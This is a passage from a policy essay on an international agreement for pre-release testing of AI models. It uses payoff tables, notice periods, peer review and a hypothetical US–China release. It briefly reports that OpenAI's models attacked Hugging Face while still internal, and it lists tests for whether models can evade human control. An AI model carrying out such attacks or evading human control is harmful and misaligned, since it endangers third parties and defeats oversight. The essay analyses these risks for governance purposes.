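| Both test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A skips | 4 − 1 = 3 | −4 − 1 = −5 | −1 |
| Both skip | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If A skips, B loses 5 by continuing to test but only 2 by skipping too, so B's threat to match is credible. If A expects B to match before the release, A will keep testing, because skipping would leave it 2 worse off. A doesn't need to be certain of this. It will keep testing if the chance of a timely match is above 60 percent, the same threshold as in Levit's subsidy game.

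The threat of matching can thus deter in both fields. But if deterrence fails and B matches, B protects its own position by doubling the danger to the rest of the world. The decision may also be hard to reverse, because a developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. A 60 percent chance of a timely match is also hard to achieve when B may not learn about the skipped test until months after the release.

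The threat to match also stops working if B takes the danger more seriously than A does. Suppose B believes it loses 6 points, instead of 1, for each untested model. If A skips testing, B loses 10 by continuing to test and 12 by matching. B will not match, and if A knows this, it can skip without fear. Britain's threat to match failed for a similar reason in Levit's game. If both countries put the danger at 6, A would lose 2 by skipping alone, so neither would need deterring. In this example, matching deters only when both governments think the danger is smaller than the prize for being first.

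B could respond without adding danger by continuing to test and agreeing with other countries to keep A's model off their markets until it passes its tests. If this removed A's whole lead, A, B and the rest of the world would each lose 1 point instead of 2. But with these numbers, the ban must remove more than three quarters of the lead for A to lose by skipping tests. If half the lead survives, A still gains 1 point and B loses 3, so B would do better to skip its own tests.

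Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a stronger version, according to Scholefield and colleagues. An international body would certify countries that enforce common AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would work best against a developer that needs foreign customers, and would put little pressure on a government that wants a model for its armed forces or to speed up its own AI research.

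Competitors can also match each other's precautions. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on its own and called on governments to require the same of other companies. If others follow, the danger falls and the company that went first is at less of a disadvantage. But nothing makes them follow unless customers, employees or governments reward the companies that do.

### A version that does not copy the breach

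An AI agreement could keep the Arrangement's notice, consultation and common lines but drop the right to match. No government has proposed this version, and its time limits are only examples.

The members would begin with a short list of tests for the most serious risks, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. They would specify how to run each test and how many days it normally takes. Otherwise a government could not object when a test was missing, because nobody would have agreed what the test was. The tests could not adjust automatically as the Arrangement's interest rates do, because no market figure measures how dangerous AI has become. National safety institutes would have to revise them, perhaps twice a year.

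A developer that wanted to skip or shorten a test would tell its own government, which would notify the other members at least ten working days before the release. The notice would name the test and give the reason and the release date, but would not include the model or any results. Any member could ask for a meeting, which would delay the release by another five working days.

The members could then adopt a common line that allowed every developer the same exception. They might need an exception if a test stopped working, or if a developer had to release an urgent fix for a security flaw. As in the Arrangement, a government that did not respond to the proposal in time would count as accepting it. The exception would expire after six months so that it did not become permanent by default.

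Experts from other members would also review each country about once a year and publish a grade. They would check whether developers had run the tests and, if not, whether the government had given notice. They would need to interview staff and embedded evaluators, since a review that relied only on the government's own report would be little better than the G20's reviews of fossil fuel subsidies. Rivals have accepted more intrusive access before. Under START I, an earlier nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at some of each other's missile facilities.

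If a developer skipped a test without an agreed exception, the other members would keep their own tests in place. They could refuse to buy the model for government use, keep it off their markets until someone had run the missing test, or run the test themselves and publish the result. Ideally, each member would write these powers into law beforehand, because officials who had to improvise would face pressure from companies in their own countries to cut testing instead.

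### One imagined release

Suppose an American company has finished a new model, but the agreed cyberattack test will take another twenty working days. A Chinese competitor is about to release a similar model that has already passed the test. The American company wants to release its own model in ten working days.

The American company tells its government, which notifies the other members the same day. China asks for a meeting, so the earliest release date is now fifteen working days away. At the meeting, Chinese officials complain that their own developer waited for the full test. The British institute suggests letting the American company release a limited version that can answer questions but not run programs. The members agree to a common line that allows this for any model still waiting for the cyberattack test. The American company gets some customers early, and its Chinese competitor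 can use the same exception next time.

If the company rejected the compromise and released the full model after fifteen days, the other members could keep it off their markets for the remaining five. If the model passed, the company would have gained and lost little, which is reasonable for a small breach. If it failed, other governments would have kept a dangerous model away from many of their citizens, though not from American users.

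The procedure would work much less well if the company published the model for anyone to download. Members could ban official use, but they could not stop people from copying the model. The ten days before release would be their only real chance to change the company's mind.

It fails completely if the company uses the model internally for months without releasing it. A test before release would also have come too late to prevent July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while they were still in the company's hands. The members could also require tests before heavy internal use, but other governments would find such use even harder to see.

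### Secrecy, speed and national security

Even a short notice would reveal to a competitor that a new model was coming, and roughly when. Former American officials hope to get information from talks with China that China may not want to give, and the reverse is also true. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles even to sharing news of incidents. Peer review would reveal more than a notice. The United States once rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' secrets, and Chatham House expects China to object to AI inspections on similar grounds.

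Leaving results out of the notice would protect some secrets but make the notice less useful. A government that learns only that a competitor has skipped a cyberattack test cannot tell whether the model is harmless or extremely dangerous. Baker and colleagues hope that technology will eventually let inspectors check a model without seeing it. Until then, members would have to choose between more secrecy and better checks.

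A delay of up to fifteen working days may seem long to a company in a close race. Developers could avoid most of it by starting the tests earlier, and some say they would welcome a slower pace. Welch reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call for one, although Trump has rejected it. Keeping the tests current may be harder. The Participants could take many years to tighten their interest rate rules, but Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about this summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Even if a committee revised the tests twice a year, they could always be out of date.

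National security is the most serious objection because the same model can write advertisements and help an army plan an attack. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in their treaty. The governments that signed the summit declarations left military uses out and would probably insist on the same exemption here. A government could then avoid the tests by claiming a release was urgent for its security.

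The Arrangement's rules on tied aid suggest a partial answer. They let a government go ahead with tied aid despite objections if it cites an overriding national interest. An AI agreement could let a government skip a test on security grounds without giving details, as long as it told the other members each time. The other members could not judge whether a particular claim was honest, but they could count the claims and publish the number in the annual review. This would work only for models whose existence a government was willing to admit.
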